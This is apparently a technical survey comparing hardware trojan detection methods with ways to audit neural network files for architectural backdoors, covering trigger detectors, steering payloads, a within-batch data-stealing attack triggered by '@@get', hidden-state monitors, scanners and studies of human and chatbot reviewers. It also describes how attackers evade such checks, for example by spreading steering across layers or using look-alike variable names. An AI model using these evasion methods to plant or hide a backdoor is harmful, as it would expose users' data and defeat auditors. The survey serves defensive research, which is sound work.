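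VeriTrust looks for inputs that the test results don't depend on. It lets the circuit's output be anything for input combinations that never came up in testing. If t₁ and t₂ were never both 1 during testing, a circuit without those two inputs would have given the same results, so VeriTrust reports both as possible trigger inputs. It also reports some inputs that aren't part of a trigger, because no practical set of tests covers every input combination.

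FANCI, from Columbia University, needs no tests. For each input of a signal it calculates a control value:

control value = (input combinations in which flipping this input changes the signal) / (all input combinations)

In the small circuit, flipping t₁ changes the output only if t₂ is 1, d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 1. That is one of the eight combinations of the other three inputs, so the control value of t₁ is 0.125. By symmetry, t₂ has the same value. The values for d₁ and d₂ are 0.375 and 0.625.

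The values are far lower for a realistic trigger. Suppose a detector compares 32 wires with a fixed pattern and outputs 1 only on an exact match. Flipping one wire changes the output only if the other 31 already match, so each wire has a control value of 2⁻³¹, or about one in 2.1 billion. FANCI can't test every combination of so many inputs, so it tests a sample. With the 32,768 samples that Zhang and colleagues used, it would almost certainly find no change and estimate the control value as zero. It then combines the values for all of a signal's inputs, for example by averaging them, and flags the signal if the result is below a threshold. FANCI's developers suggested a threshold of 0.001.

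*A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods for Malicious Circuit* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which outside teams tried to get backdoors past FANCI. The teams could write their own designs, and some supplied no source code or specification. FANCI's developers had about three days to check all the submissions and spent roughly an hour per design following up the tool's results by hand. They found every backdoor with a rare trigger, including one activated by a 66-bit code.

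FANCI is designed to look only for idle logic, so it missed most of the backdoors that were often active, such as one that switched on with the chip's reset signal. Ordinary testing has a good chance of exposing these backdoors, so Waksman and colleagues recommend using it together with FANCI.

### How attackers answered

Each method worked well against the trojans that existed when it came out. FANCI and VeriTrust both flagged every trojan in Trust-Hub, the standard public collection. Attackers then designed new trojans to evade these methods.

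*Defeating UCI* (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011) presents malicious circuits that UCI does not flag. Duque Antón and colleagues explain that an ordinary test can affect such a trojan's logic without completing the trigger, so the logic no longer looks unused.

Zhang and colleagues, whose research group had also developed VeriTrust, defeated FANCI and VeriTrust a year after their publication. They spread the trigger logic over several clock cycles and mixed it with the circuit's normal logic. Both tools examine the logic between one set of memory cells and the next, and no single stage looked unusual. The trojans' combined control values in FANCI were around 0.1, a hundred times the suggested threshold. Raising the threshold far enough to catch them also flagged between 30.8% and 44.1% of the harmless signals in five test circuits. UCI and VeriTrust also missed ten trojans in a processor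 once all twelve test programs had run. With fewer tests, both tools flagged some of the trojans but also far more harmless logic.

FANCI could follow signals across several stages, which would make the tiny control values reappear. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of stages, and benign inputs also have small control values across that many stages.

Each method measures one property over a limited part of the circuit. An attacker who knows the property and the part can make a trojan look ordinary there, and a defender who widens the search also flags legitimate logic. In *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks*, Yasaei, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead trained a neural network on graphs of clean and infected designs, so they didn't have to choose a property by hand. The network found 97% of trojans in high-level design code and 84% in netlists.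 A similar classifier for model graphs would need many varied examples of architectural backdoors, but researchers have published few.

### Idle logic in a model graph

UCI works on model graphs almost unchanged. The auditor runs the model on several thousand ordinary inputs and looks for nodes whose output always equals one of their inputs. In the running example, the last node adds c·d(x) to the scores f(x). Without the trigger, c·d(x) is zero, so the node's output equals f(x). The auditor can find this node without knowing anything about c or d or having a copy of f.

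The other payloads leave the same trace, a node that normally changes nothing. A node that multiplies the scores by 1 − d\*(x) normally multiplies them by one. A steering payload normally adds zero to the hidden state, and a node that selects between the model's answer and the attacker's normally passes on the model's answer.

As in trigger testing, some harmless nodes stay idle. A node that masks padding (filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length) has no effect if every test text is full length. The auditor can activate many such nodes by adding tests, such as texts of different lengths, and give the rest to a solver. Because this check requires exact equality, it would miss the faint detectors that Langford and colleagues describe, which change the output slightly on ordinary inputs.

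Control values are harder to adapt because tensor operators handle numbers, which can be changed in many ways. The version below is an original adaptation, not a published method. It measures how often a given value in the graph changes when one token in a random input is replaced with another random token.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, replacing one of the three trigger tokens changes d(x) only if the other two already match, which happens once in 2.5 billion inputs. Either the old token or the new one must also match, which happens about once in 25,000 replacements. The control value is therefore about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Briglia and colleagues' detector needs only one token, anywhere in the prompt, so its control value is about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Both values are well below FANCI's threshold of 0.001.

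The auditor has to calculate this for intermediate values, not only for the final scores. Every token also passes through the honest classifier, so changing a token nearly always changes the scores a little, even without a backdoor. The same problem arises with chips. Waksman and colleagues note that FANCI might have missed the 66-bit code if it had compared only the design's inputs with its outputs.

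Control values also help distinguish a trigger detector from an ordinary routing layer. If a language model routes each token to 8 of 128 sub-networks and uses them evenly, each sub-network handles about 6% of tokens, and changing a token will often change the routing. A trigger detector rarely responds to a changed token, but when it does, the model's output changes completely. An auditor can look for that combination by measuring how often the inputs change a control value, then forcing the value to change and checking the effect on the output.

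An auditor should measure control values on realistic inputs as well as random ones, particularly for images. HiddenLayer's ResNet backdoor fires if any pixel is red enough. Suppose one random colour in a thousand passes its three comparisons. A random image of 224 × 224 pixels then contains about 50 such pixels, so the detector is always on and changing one pixel has no effect, whereas on ordinary photographs the detector is nearly always off.

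Model graphs are easier to check than netlists in two ways. An ONNX graph has no memory cells inside it, so an auditor can follow a signal from input to output without stopping at the boundaries that Zhang and colleagues exploited, although a language model's cache brings those boundaries back. False alarms also take less work to check. Flagging 40% of a processor's wires leaves many thousands to examine, whereas the ResNet-18 that Rahaman and colleagues examined has only 49 nodes, few enough for a person to read them all.

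### Signs of a trigger detector

An auditor can also search the graph for the parts a backdoor needs. There are three signs to look for, based on published backdoor designs, but all three also appear in models without backdoors.

| Sign | In a backdoor | In an honest model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a stored constant | The three token comparisons in the running example | A check for the padding token |
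| Path from input to output that skips all learned layers | The path through d(x) to the final scores | A list of forbidden moves that a game-playing model applies to its output |
| Selection between two outputs | The choice between the model's next token and the attacker's | A step that discards overlapping boxes in an object detector |

The first sign depends on how the attacker writes the comparison. Briglia and colleagues use no comparison operator. Langford and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot list all the ways to build a logic gate, because the number of ways grows exponentially with the number of operations. They suggest instead banning any chain of several operations with no learned weights, with exceptions for known legitimate chains such as the Mish activation function. This rule would catch Briglia and colleagues' detector, which applies six such operations in a row. But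 exporters often split legitimate operations, such as normalisation, into similar chains, so the list of exceptions would have to be long.

Taken literally, the second sign is too narrow, because some backdoors have no path that avoids every learned layer. A steering payload joins the hidden state halfway through the network, and its effect then passes through all the remaining learned layers. The original checkerboard backdoor also passes through learned layers on its way to the output.

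A better test is to trace where the raw input goes. In most language models, the token IDs go to the embedding layer and perhaps to a padding check. Briglia and colleagues' backdoor also sends them to a layer deep inside the model, such as layer 24 in Qwen3-VL. That connection is hard to justify, whatever formula it leads to. It also makes one layer different from its neighbours in a model that otherwise repeats the same block.

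Langford and colleagues propose broadening this search to trace every value an attacker could interpret without knowing the trained weights. A typical network has few such values, and they include the class scores that the GoogLeNet backdoor reads.

The search is complete only if the attacker doesn't know those weights, as when someone publishes an untrained architecture. But an attacker who edits a trained network can study its hidden states, find one that reliably indicates some pattern in the input, and attach a detector there. The auditor would then have to treat every value in the graph as a possible starting point.

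### What commercial scanners flag

At least two security companies look for architectural backdoors in public model files. Protect AI, whose scanner now belongs to Palo Alto Networks, developed PAIT-ONNX-200, a rule for ONNX files. Palo Alto Networks' *Architectural Backdoors* describes the target as "typically a parallel path from model input to model output", which is close to the second sign in the table. It gives no exact criteria and no error rates. Users who receive a warning can view the graph in Netron, a free program that draws model graphs, or contact the model's creator.

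JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* defines a similar category, which covers hidden layers that activate under certain conditions, structures that bypass important computations, and conditional paths. JFrog also gives no error rates and does not say how many models it has flagged.

According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), the company's scanner had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. That total covers every kind of threat, including files that run code when a user opens them, and Protect AI does not say how many of the issues were architectural backdoors. By then, the company had extended its backdoor detection to TensorFlow files, and it said it was still working to reduce both false positives and false negatives.

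The scanner has flagged models that seem unlikely to be attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* (2024) gives a game-playing model the result "Suspicious" under PAIT-ONNX-200, and Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* (2026) gives the same result for an NVIDIA release scanned in July 2026. The company does not identify the nodes responsible or provide a manual analysis in either case, so both flags are unconfirmed. The rule's general description states that a flagged model "contains an architectural backdoor", a stronger claim than "Suspicious".

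The flag on the game-playing model has a plausible innocent explanation. Game-playing programs often receive a list of currently illegal moves and use it near the output to exclude those moves. The list then reaches the output without passing through any learned layer, which would fit the rule. Someone would have to open the graph to tell whether this caused the flag.

Even a fairly accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner finds every backdoor but also flags 1% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models it would flag about 101, of which 100 would be clean. Someone would therefore still have to examine each flagged model to determine whether it has a backdoor.

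### How well people recognise a backdoor

Two small studies tested whether people can spot suspicious structure by reading a model's code. Langford and colleagues recruited eleven students and researchers from a university computer science department. They first showed participants pairs of networks, without mentioning backdoors, and asked which they preferred. When one of the two had a backdoor, participants chose it a third of the time. They based their choices mainly on simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

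The researchers then explained that some networks might contain backdoors and gave participants two minutes to inspect each network. By the counts for individual networks, participants found the backdoor in 11 of the 30 cases where there was one (37%). The paper also gives "10 out of 55", but 25 of those 55 cases involved clean networks. Participants also suspected something in 40% of the clean networks, so a reviewer's suspicion was hardly evidence of a backdoor. They were unsure of about half of their correct answers.

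Detection rates varied widely between networks. Participants found the backdoor in EfficientNetV2 in four of five attempts, but the one in GoogLeNet in only one of eight. They most often wrongly suspected standard code that downloads trained weights from a web link, followed by code that rescales an image using fixed numbers. Both are reasonable things for a security reviewer to question.

Briglia and colleagues repeated the exercise with larger models and fourteen practitioners, including three from industry. Each participant received clean and backdoored code for Qwen3-VL and for BLIP, an image search model. Nobody raised a security concern in the first 15 minutes. Eight of the fourteen preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP, in some cases because the extra code looked like an additional feature.

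After a warning and five more minutes, one participant found the added logic in Qwen3-VL, but nobody found it in BLIP. The added code made up only 1% to 1.5% of each file, although the participants already had the right files, whereas a real auditor would have to search a whole repository.

Both teams say that their samples are too small for statistical conclusions. The time limits were also severe. Five minutes is very little time to read four long files, and a professional auditor might spend days on one model. The studies are good evidence that a backdoor can survive routine code review, but weak evidence about what a determined reader would find.

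Langford and colleagues also tested people on Python code, where some tricks work that fail in a graph. One of their backdoors, in a Swin Transformer, relies on variables whose names look like "x" but use Cyrillic and Coptic letters. Participants found it in only one of six attempts, even though the editing software displayed a warning. In an exported graph the names don't matter, because every edge shows which result a node uses. An auditor could also trace the raw input first and give the reviewer only the nodes on unexpected paths, about ten in the running example.

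A drawing of the graph is not always enough to spot a backdoor, however. Langford and colleagues point out that part of YOLOv5, a widely used and harmless object detector, looks much like one. Some drawing tools also omit parts of the graph. Torchviz, for example, shows only components with learned parameters, so most architectural backdoors don't appear in its drawings.

### Language models as reviewers

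Langford and colleagues also gave their six backdoored networks to two chatbots in January 2024. Google's Bard identified the backdoor in about half of them when asked directly, which was better than the human participants did. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 found almost nothing, though it flagged the strange letters in Swin Transformer as a possible typing error.

The number of false alarms depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether there was "anything suspicious" in two clean networks, each chatbot listed between four and nine harmless components per network. When they asked it to identify a backdoor, neither chatbot named any components.

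Both chatbots are far behind current models, so these results are a poor guide to how useful a language model would be to an auditor now. Repeating the test with current models would take few resources. The new test should include many more clean networks, because a reviewer that finds every backdoor is of little use if it also reports one in every clean network. It should also let the language model run the code and trace the graph, as a human auditor would.

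## The case for measuring the model while it runs

A company that receives finished chips can't inspect the circuit without destroying the chip, so engineers often measure the chip's power use and timing from outside, which is called side-channel analysis. This can find a trojan that nobody has triggered, because even a dormant trojan's gates draw power and slow down the signals they connect to. Running a neural network also takes time and energy, and it produces intermediate values that an auditor can record.

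### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

A chip's power consumption is roughly

P = E·f·N + V·I

where f is the clock frequency, N is the number of gates that switch per cycle, E is the energy each switch takes, V is the supply voltage and I is the leakage current, which flows whether or not anything switches. A dormant trojan adds to both terms, because its gates leak current and its trigger detector switches as the signals it watches change. But the addition is tiny. A trojan with 0.01% of the chip's gates adds about 0.01% to the leakage, while two clean chips of the same design can differ by several percent because of manufacturing variation.

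Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed a solution in 2007. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, describes the procedure:

1. Run a fixed set of tests on a few chips from the batch and record their power consumption.
2. Build a fingerprint from the measurements, including how much they vary between chips.
3. Take those chips apart and compare them with the original design, to confirm that they are clean.
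4. Run the same tests on the other chips and flag any that don't fit the fingerprint.

Averaging many runs removes measurement noise, which changes from run to run, but not manufacturing variation, which is fixed in each chip. Agrawal and colleagues instead worked out how clean chips typically differ from each other. For example, one chip might draw slightly more power throughout a test, while a trojan draws extra power only at certain moments. Removing the typical differences from the measurements can make a small trojan signal stand out.

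In simulations of encryption chips, the method detected trojans about 0.1% to 0.01% of the chip's size. Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, argued that it works only when the trojan is fairly large and the variation is fairly low. With variation of up to 7.5% either way, they expected total power to be too coarse to reveal small trojans.

They measured delays instead, because a trojan that is tiny compared with the chip can still be large compared with one signal path. They simulated 990 clean copies of an encryption circuit and recorded 10,432 delays for each, one for every combination of 163 test inputs and 64 outputs. For each output, they reduced the delays to three numbers, plotted each copy as a point in three dimensions, and drew the smallest convex shape containing all the points. A chip counts as clean only if it falls inside or near all 64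 shapes.

This method caught every chip with a small comparator trojan, which took up 0.13% of the circuit, but only 36% of chips with a counter trojan almost six times as large. The comparator's payload is part of a signal path, so the signal passes through an extra gate. The counter only taps a wire, which slows the signal much less. Jin and Makris used all their clean chips to draw the shapes and tested no other clean chips, so the false positive rate is unknown.

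Both results come from simulations. *Experimental Analysis of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection* reports success on 40 manufactured chips, using small oscillating circuits as power sensors, but the designer has to build these sensors into the chip.

### Dormant trojans in power traces

In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026) looked for dormant trojans in measurements from real hardware. They used public power traces from a reprogrammable chip that ran an encryption algorithm and contained one of eight trojans that leak the secret key. They converted each trace into a spectrum, which shows how strong each frequency is, and cut it into 79 pieces. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to tell traces with a dormant trojan from traces without one.

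Average accuracy was 89.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. It ranged from 77.3% to 100%, depending on the trojan. The easiest trojans contain a counter that runs on every clock cycle, even before the trigger arrives. The two that work by changing the leakage current averaged 83%. (The paper is not quite clear about its clean class, which it labels "TrojanDisabled", a term it also uses for dormant trojans.)

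These figures show that a dormant trojan can leave a usable signal, but they don't show that the method would find an unknown trojan. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate network for each trojan, using labelled traces of that trojan from a single board. They only simulated manufacturing variation, by adding noise, and the strongest noise reduced accuracy to 80.4%.

A second method from the same laboratory needs less knowledge of the trojan. In *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026) trained a network only on clean traces to predict the next power reading from the previous 50. Large prediction errors suggest a trojan, though setting the threshold still takes a few labelled examples. They simulated dormant trojans by adding random noise to clean traces. Accuracy was 92.2% when the noise was 5% of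 peak power and 55.7% when it was 1%. A real trojan might look quite different from random noise.

An attacker can also remove the signal. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, designed a fairly large trojan with a transistor that cuts off the trojan's power while it is dormant. In simulations of 200 clean and 200 infected chips, the power measurements of the two groups overlapped completely. But when the trojan switched on, the chip drew more power than it had a moment earlier. Jin and Sullivan therefore proposed a sensor that monitors each chip throughout its working life and raises an alarm if power leaves the range measured for that chip.

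### What is left to measure in a model file

Physical measurement adds little for an auditor who has the model's graph, because the auditor can count exactly how much arithmetic each operation does.

In the running example, counting is much more precise than measuring power. A language model with 7 billion weights does about 14 billion multiplications and additions per token. The trigger detector d(x) and its payload add perhaps a few dozen, or a few parts in a billion. No power meter could detect that increase, but the ten added nodes are visible in the file.

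Measurement is more useful when the auditor can't get the model's graph, for example because a company offers the model only through a website or delivers it as a compiled program. For a compiled program, timing is still a second choice to checking the compiled graph after all optimisations, which Langford and colleagues recommend. This check is possible if the compiler can export the graph.

The hardware methods apply directly if the model is built as a chip. Clements and Lao consider a designer who builds the trained weights into a circuit so that the model runs faster, and a factory that then alters the circuit. Their trojans changed an average of only 0.03% of the neurons in one layer of a small image classifier. The buyer of such a chip could fingerprint it as Agrawal and colleagues did, but would need some verified clean chips.

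### Running time

Architectural backdoors can measurably slow a model. Langford and colleagues timed all twelve of their backdoor types, mainly using ResNet18. The table gives the increase in running time.

| Path | Goal | Operator-based detector | Constant-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Targeted | 11,380% | 4.5% |
| Shared | Untargeted | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Separate | Targeted | 6.0% | 4.6% |
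| Separate | Untargeted | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Interleaved | Targeted | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| Interleaved | Untargeted | 8.0% | 6.4% |

The paper gives the median as 5.4%, but the median of the twelve figures is 5.7%. The extreme case makes the network about 115 times slower and uses an unusually large amount of memory, so any user would notice it. The other eleven add between 3.5% and 8.0%.

These increases are far larger than the added arithmetic would suggest. A likely reason is that a graphics processor takes several microseconds to start an operator, however little it computes. ResNet18 has only a few dozen operators, so ten more make a difference. A large language model runs thousands of operators for each token, so the same ten would probably add well under 1%.

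An auditor can recognise a 5% slowdown only by knowing how long the clean model should take. That depends on the processor, the software version, the input length and how many requests the computer handles at once. It also depends on which clean model the auditor uses for comparison. Langford and colleagues point out that the ResNet18 in a popular software library differs from the one in the original paper, and that another widely used version differs from both. If one version runs 5% slower than another, the cause may be an ordinary design choice.

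The two kinds of noise in chip measurements have counterparts here. An auditor of an online service can average out random network delays by sending thousands of requests. Averaging does not remove lasting differences, such as those caused by an older processor or a slower software library, and users usually don't know which processor or library the provider uses.

Timing is most informative for a company that has a trusted original model and pays someone else to run it. The company can time its own copy on the same type of processor with the same software and compare the result with the provider's timing. If it can also obtain the provider's file, comparing the two files' hashes is more reliable.

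If a backdoor uses a branch, comparing the running times of requests to the released model might reveal it, even without the original model. The malicious branch runs only when the trigger is present, so a request with the trigger might take longer than an ordinary one of the same length. But the auditor has to send the trigger to see the difference.

### Monitoring the hidden states

The closest software counterpart to Jin and Sullivan's power sensor is a monitor that records a model's intermediate values while the model is in use. Briglia and colleagues built one to detect their own steering backdoors, which add a fixed vector to the hidden state at one layer. Neighbouring layers usually produce similar hidden states, so adding the vector should make the states of one neighbouring pair less similar.

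The monitor measures likeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose, for simplicity, that the hidden state would not change between two layers, and that its length is 10. The similarity is then 1. If a backdoor adds a perpendicular vector of length 5, the new state has length √125, and the similarity drops to 10/√125, or about 0.89. Later layers pass on the altered state, so the similarity drops mainly at the layer where the backdoor adds the vector.

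The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on clean inputs for the task and record the hidden state after every layer.
2. Calculate the similarity between each layer and the next. The image search model BLIP gives 12 numbers per input. For Qwen3-VL, the researchers calculated three similarities for each of 36 pairs of layers: one for the whole sequence of tokens, one for the average token and one for the last token. This gives 108 numbers.
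3. Train an isolation forest on these numbers. This standard anomaly detector repeatedly splits the data at random values. An unusual input is soon separated from the rest, while a typical one takes many more splits.
4. Use a separate set of clean inputs to choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate.
5. Calculate the same numbers for every new input, and raise an alarm if its score is past the threshold.

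| Model | Triggered inputs flagged | False positive rate | Trigger ranked as the main cause | Alarm stopped after removing or correcting the top-ranked word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 92.4% of 1,500 | 9.93% | 94.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 100% of 500 | 2.6% | 99.8% | 98.2% |

The last two columns may be the most useful for an audit. After an alarm, Briglia and colleagues estimated which word contributed most to the unusual score, and it was nearly always the trigger. One successful attack could therefore reveal the trigger, which the defender could use to reproduce the behaviour and look for the logic responsible.

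False alarms would be a serious problem in a busy service. At a rate of 2.6%, a million ordinary requests would produce 26,000 of them. The defender could group the alarms by the word that caused them and look for a recurring word, but Briglia and colleagues did not test this.

### What the monitor misses

Without the trigger, a steering backdoor adds zero to the hidden state, so all the similarities are the same as in a clean model. An auditor could run the monitor on a million ordinary prompts before release and learn nothing about the backdoor. The monitor therefore can't show in advance that a model is safe, though it can detect an attack in progress.

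It would also miss the backdoor in the running example, even with the trigger present. g adds the payload c to the final scores, after the last layer, so its hidden states are exactly the same as those of the honest classifier f. Briglia and colleagues tested only steering payloads inserted at a single layer, one for each model.

They also expect that an attacker who knows about the monitor could weaken the signal by spreading the steering over several layers. In the example above, the attacker could replace the vector of length 5 with one of length 0.5 at each of ten layers. The total change would be the same, but the first vector would reduce the similarity only to about 0.999.

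An auditor who has the graph could monitor the trigger detector more directly. Structural analysis produces a list of nodes whose values never change on ordinary inputs. The auditor could record these values while the model runs and raise an alarm whenever one changes. This is an original suggestion, not a published method. In the running example, d(x) would change from 0 to 1 as soon as the trigger arrived, regardless of where the payload acted or how small it was. The method would work less well for faint detectors, whose output varies all the time, and harmless idle nodes would cause some false alarms.

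### Clean inputs as a reference

The monitor doesn't need a trusted original, but it does use clean inputs as a reference for how this particular model normally processes the task. It compares each new input with that reference.

The monitor's reference comes from the suspect model itself, so it is weaker than the one Agrawal and colleagues used. They took their reference chips apart to confirm that they were clean. If the added logic changes the model's behaviour on every input, the change becomes part of the monitor's reference. The monitor can therefore show that an input is unusual for this model, but not that somebody has altered the model.

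The reference also depends on calibration inputs that don't contain the trigger. Briglia and colleagues could ensure this for Qwen3-VL because they knew the trigger was the word "image", but a real defender wouldn't know that. This hardly matters with a rare trigger, since ordinary text won't contain it. But "image" is common in questions about pictures, so a defender who collected such questions would probably include some triggered ones. The monitor could then learn to treat the backdoor's effect as normal.

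## The case for proving a security property without a reference

An auditor without a trusted original may still know something that a clean design must never do. For example, an encryption chip must never send its secret key to an output pin. If the auditor proves that a design obeys this rule on every input, the design can't contain a trojan that breaks the rule, however rare the trigger. The proof doesn't require a trusted original or a full description of what the design should compute.

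### Following a secret through a circuit

Many such rules are forms of non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced to define when a system protects one user's sensitive input from other users. The sensitive input must not affect anything the others can observe. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) explains that the idea also works in reverse. An engineer can mark untrusted data instead of secret data and prove that it never reaches a trusted output.

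Chip engineers check these rules with information-flow tracking. At the level of gates, they pair every wire with a label that is 1 if the marked data can affect the wire, and they add "shadow logic" to compute the labels. For an AND gate with inputs a and b, whose labels are a′ and b′, the rule is

output label = (a′ AND b) OR (b′ AND a) OR (a′ AND b′)

If a is secret and b is public, the gate's output is labeled secret only when b is 1, because when b is 0 the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about a.

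*Secure Instruction and Data-Level Information Flow Tracking Model for RISC-V* (2023) describes a small example trojan. Four data inputs pass through OR and XOR gates into a NAND gate, whose other input is the trigger T. While T is 0, the NAND gate always outputs 1, so the data has no effect. When T is 1, the output is the inverse of the data signal. A simulation that never sets T to 1 would miss the flow from the data to the output, but a solver that analyzes the shadow logic can find the case T = 1.

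*Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to purchased design blocks. The researchers showed how to defeat several earlier detection methods. Their own method correctly identified trojans in the Trust-Hub collection without knowledge of the blocks' inner workings.

However, the engineer has to decide in advance which harm to rule out. Duque Antón and colleagues point out that such proofs cover only the payloads somebody thought to model. A rule that protects the key doesn't rule out a trojan that drains the battery, and labels on wires don't show when a key leaks through power consumption.

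### The same input with a different past

Duque Antón and colleagues found a rule that covers almost any payload in non-interfering accelerators, which are circuits whose result for one input doesn't depend on earlier or later inputs. An encryption circuit is a typical example, because the same text and key should always give the same result.

Their miter feeds identical inputs to two copies of the suspect circuit with different histories, so a trojan can be about to act in one copy while still dormant in the other. If the copies can ever differ, the solver returns an example that points to the payload. The method also lists any signals that the inputs can't reach, since a trojan that depends only on a timer could be among them.

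The tests covered 28 infected encryption circuits from Trust-Hub. The triggers were particular sequences of texts or counts of events, and the payloads included leaking keys by radio, draining the battery and flipping bits of the result. The method found all 28. The first step of the proof exposed 23, later steps four, and the list of unreachable signals one. The method also proved the clean versions free of such trojans, with only two false alarms, and each step took one to three seconds.

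A similar proof could detect a counting trigger in a released model. This is an original suggestion, not a published method. Suppose an image classifier's Python code counts requests and changes its answers after the thousandth. A classifier without such a trigger gives the same answer to the same image every time, so an auditor could use a solver to search for an image on which two copies with different counts give different answers. This property doesn't apply to a chatbot, because its reply should depend on earlier messages in the conversation.

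The method doesn't cover trojans whose whole trigger is in the current input, because both copies receive the trigger at the same time and misbehave in the same way. Duque Antón and colleagues left three such circuits out of their tests. Most published architectural backdoors also have their whole trigger in the current input. In the running example, two copies of g always agree, whether or not x contains the trigger.

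### One user's trigger and another user's answer

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, found a rule that does carry over to ordinary model graphs: when a server processes requests from several users in one batch, one user's data should never affect another's answer. Servers often batch requests this way to make better use of the hardware, and each user's data has its own row in the model's tensors.

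An attacker who can edit the graph can break this isolation and then send a request containing the trigger. Küchler and colleagues built three attacks:

- "Get" copies the victim's output into the attacker's answer.
- "Set" replaces the victim's output with the attacker's.
- "Steer" pushes the victim's hidden state in a chosen direction, for example towards biased replies. It can also make the model repeat the victim's question before answering, which exposes the question as well as the answer.

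Küchler and colleagues added the logic to Gemma-2B, a language model from Google. To detect a prompt that starts with "@@get", the graph adds up some cached values from the first attention layer and checks whether the sum is within 0.01 of 27.06, a number they found by running the trigger through the model once. The result of the check, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, serves as a row number. The graph copies that row into row 0, which belongs to the attacker, so the trigger replaces the attacker's row with row 1, which belongs to the victim. Without the trigger, row 0 is copied onto itself and stays the same.

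The get and set attacks together add 19 operators to a graph of more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a file of 5.7 gigabytes. They always work once triggered, whereas steering works only some of the time.

### Labels that can only spread

The team's defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, is a form of information-flow tracking for ONNX graphs. It numbers the users in the batch and works out whose inputs could affect each value in the graph. If every value in each user's output depends only on that user's input, the checker has proved that the graph keeps the users' data separate.

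Storing a full list of users for every value would be expensive, because a batch of 64 users has 2⁶⁴ possible lists. The checker only needs to know whether a value depends on no user, one user or several. It therefore stores just the lowest and highest user numbers, along with a flag for random values. When an operator combines two values, the checker combines their labels by the rule

(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

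User 2's input has the label (2, 2). A weight has the neutral label (+∞, −∞), which doesn't change any label it is combined with. A value that depends on users 1 and 3 has the label (1, 3), and adding user 2's data leaves that label unchanged. The label therefore doesn't show whether user 2 is involved, but the check doesn't require that information because the value already mixes data from different users.

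A mixed label can never become single again. Its first number is smaller than its second, and further combinations can only lower the first or raise the second, so they can never become equal. An attacker therefore can't hide a leak by adding more operators after it.

Each type of operator needs its own rule. ReLU passes on its input's label, and addition combines the labels of the two numbers it adds. An operator that only rearranges data rearranges the labels in the same way.

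The table follows a batch of three users through two operators, starting from the same input labels each time.

| User | Input label | After multiplication by weights | After dynamic quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (1, 3) |

Multiplication by weights doesn't mix data from different users. Each number in user 1's new row is a weighted sum of numbers from user 1's old row, so the rule combines the label (1, 1) only with itself and with neutral labels.

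Dynamic quantisation speeds up a model by converting its intermediate values, as it runs, to whole numbers from 0 to 255. The ONNX operator for this sets the step size from the smallest and largest values across all users in the tensor. Suppose the values run from 0 to 2.55 and the largest belongs to user 3. The step is then 0.01, and user 1's value of 0.24 is stored as 24, which still represents 0.24. If user 3's value were 25.5 instead, the step would be 0.1 and user 1's 0.24 would be stored as 2, which represents 0.20, so user 3 would have changed user 1's data without either user knowing. The step size depends on all three users, so its label is (1, 3), and every value the operator produces gets that label too.

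The get attack fails the check in a similar way. The row that the graph fetches could belong to the attacker or the victim, so its label is mixed even if the trigger never occurs. The checker doesn't have to find the trigger or analyze the detector, because labels pass through any calculation. This includes detectors built from a cryptographic hash or learned features, which a solver might not be able to analyze.

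The checker can raise false alarms because it ignores the actual values. If a graph adds user 2's number to user 1's and then subtracts it again, the result has a mixed label even though user 2 has no effect on it, apart from rounding. A failure therefore shows only a possible leak, though a pass still proves isolation.

### The survey of public models

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community collection on Hugging Face. They selected 519 repositories with permissive licences, which gave them 1,680 model files, about a terabyte of data.

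| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leaks between users | 361 | 21.5% |
| Possible leak found | 269 | 16.0% |
| Undecided | 1,050 | 62.5% |

Küchler and colleagues traced the 269 leaks to the dynamic quantisation operator and regard them as unintentional. Such a leak may be hard to exploit, because the attacker learns about other users only through small changes in rounding. They also cite work by Hayes and colleagues and by Yona and colleagues, who found accidental leaks between users in some models that route tokens to different sub-networks.

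A file could remain undecided because it fails ONNX's validity check, because the size of some tensor depends on the data, or because the graph contains an operator for which the checker has no rule. The analysis also requires specifying which dimension of each input separates the users, which is hard to work out automatically for hundreds of unfamiliar models. An engineer who deploys one model should know how it arranges its batches, so the undecided share would probably be lower in practice.

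Accidental leaks also make deliberate ones harder to find. Once dynamic quantisation has mixed all the labels, a backdoor later in the graph can't mix them any further. An auditor could replace the operator with one that sets a separate step size for each user, then run the checker again. (This is an original suggestion, and the replacement would slightly change the model's outputs.)

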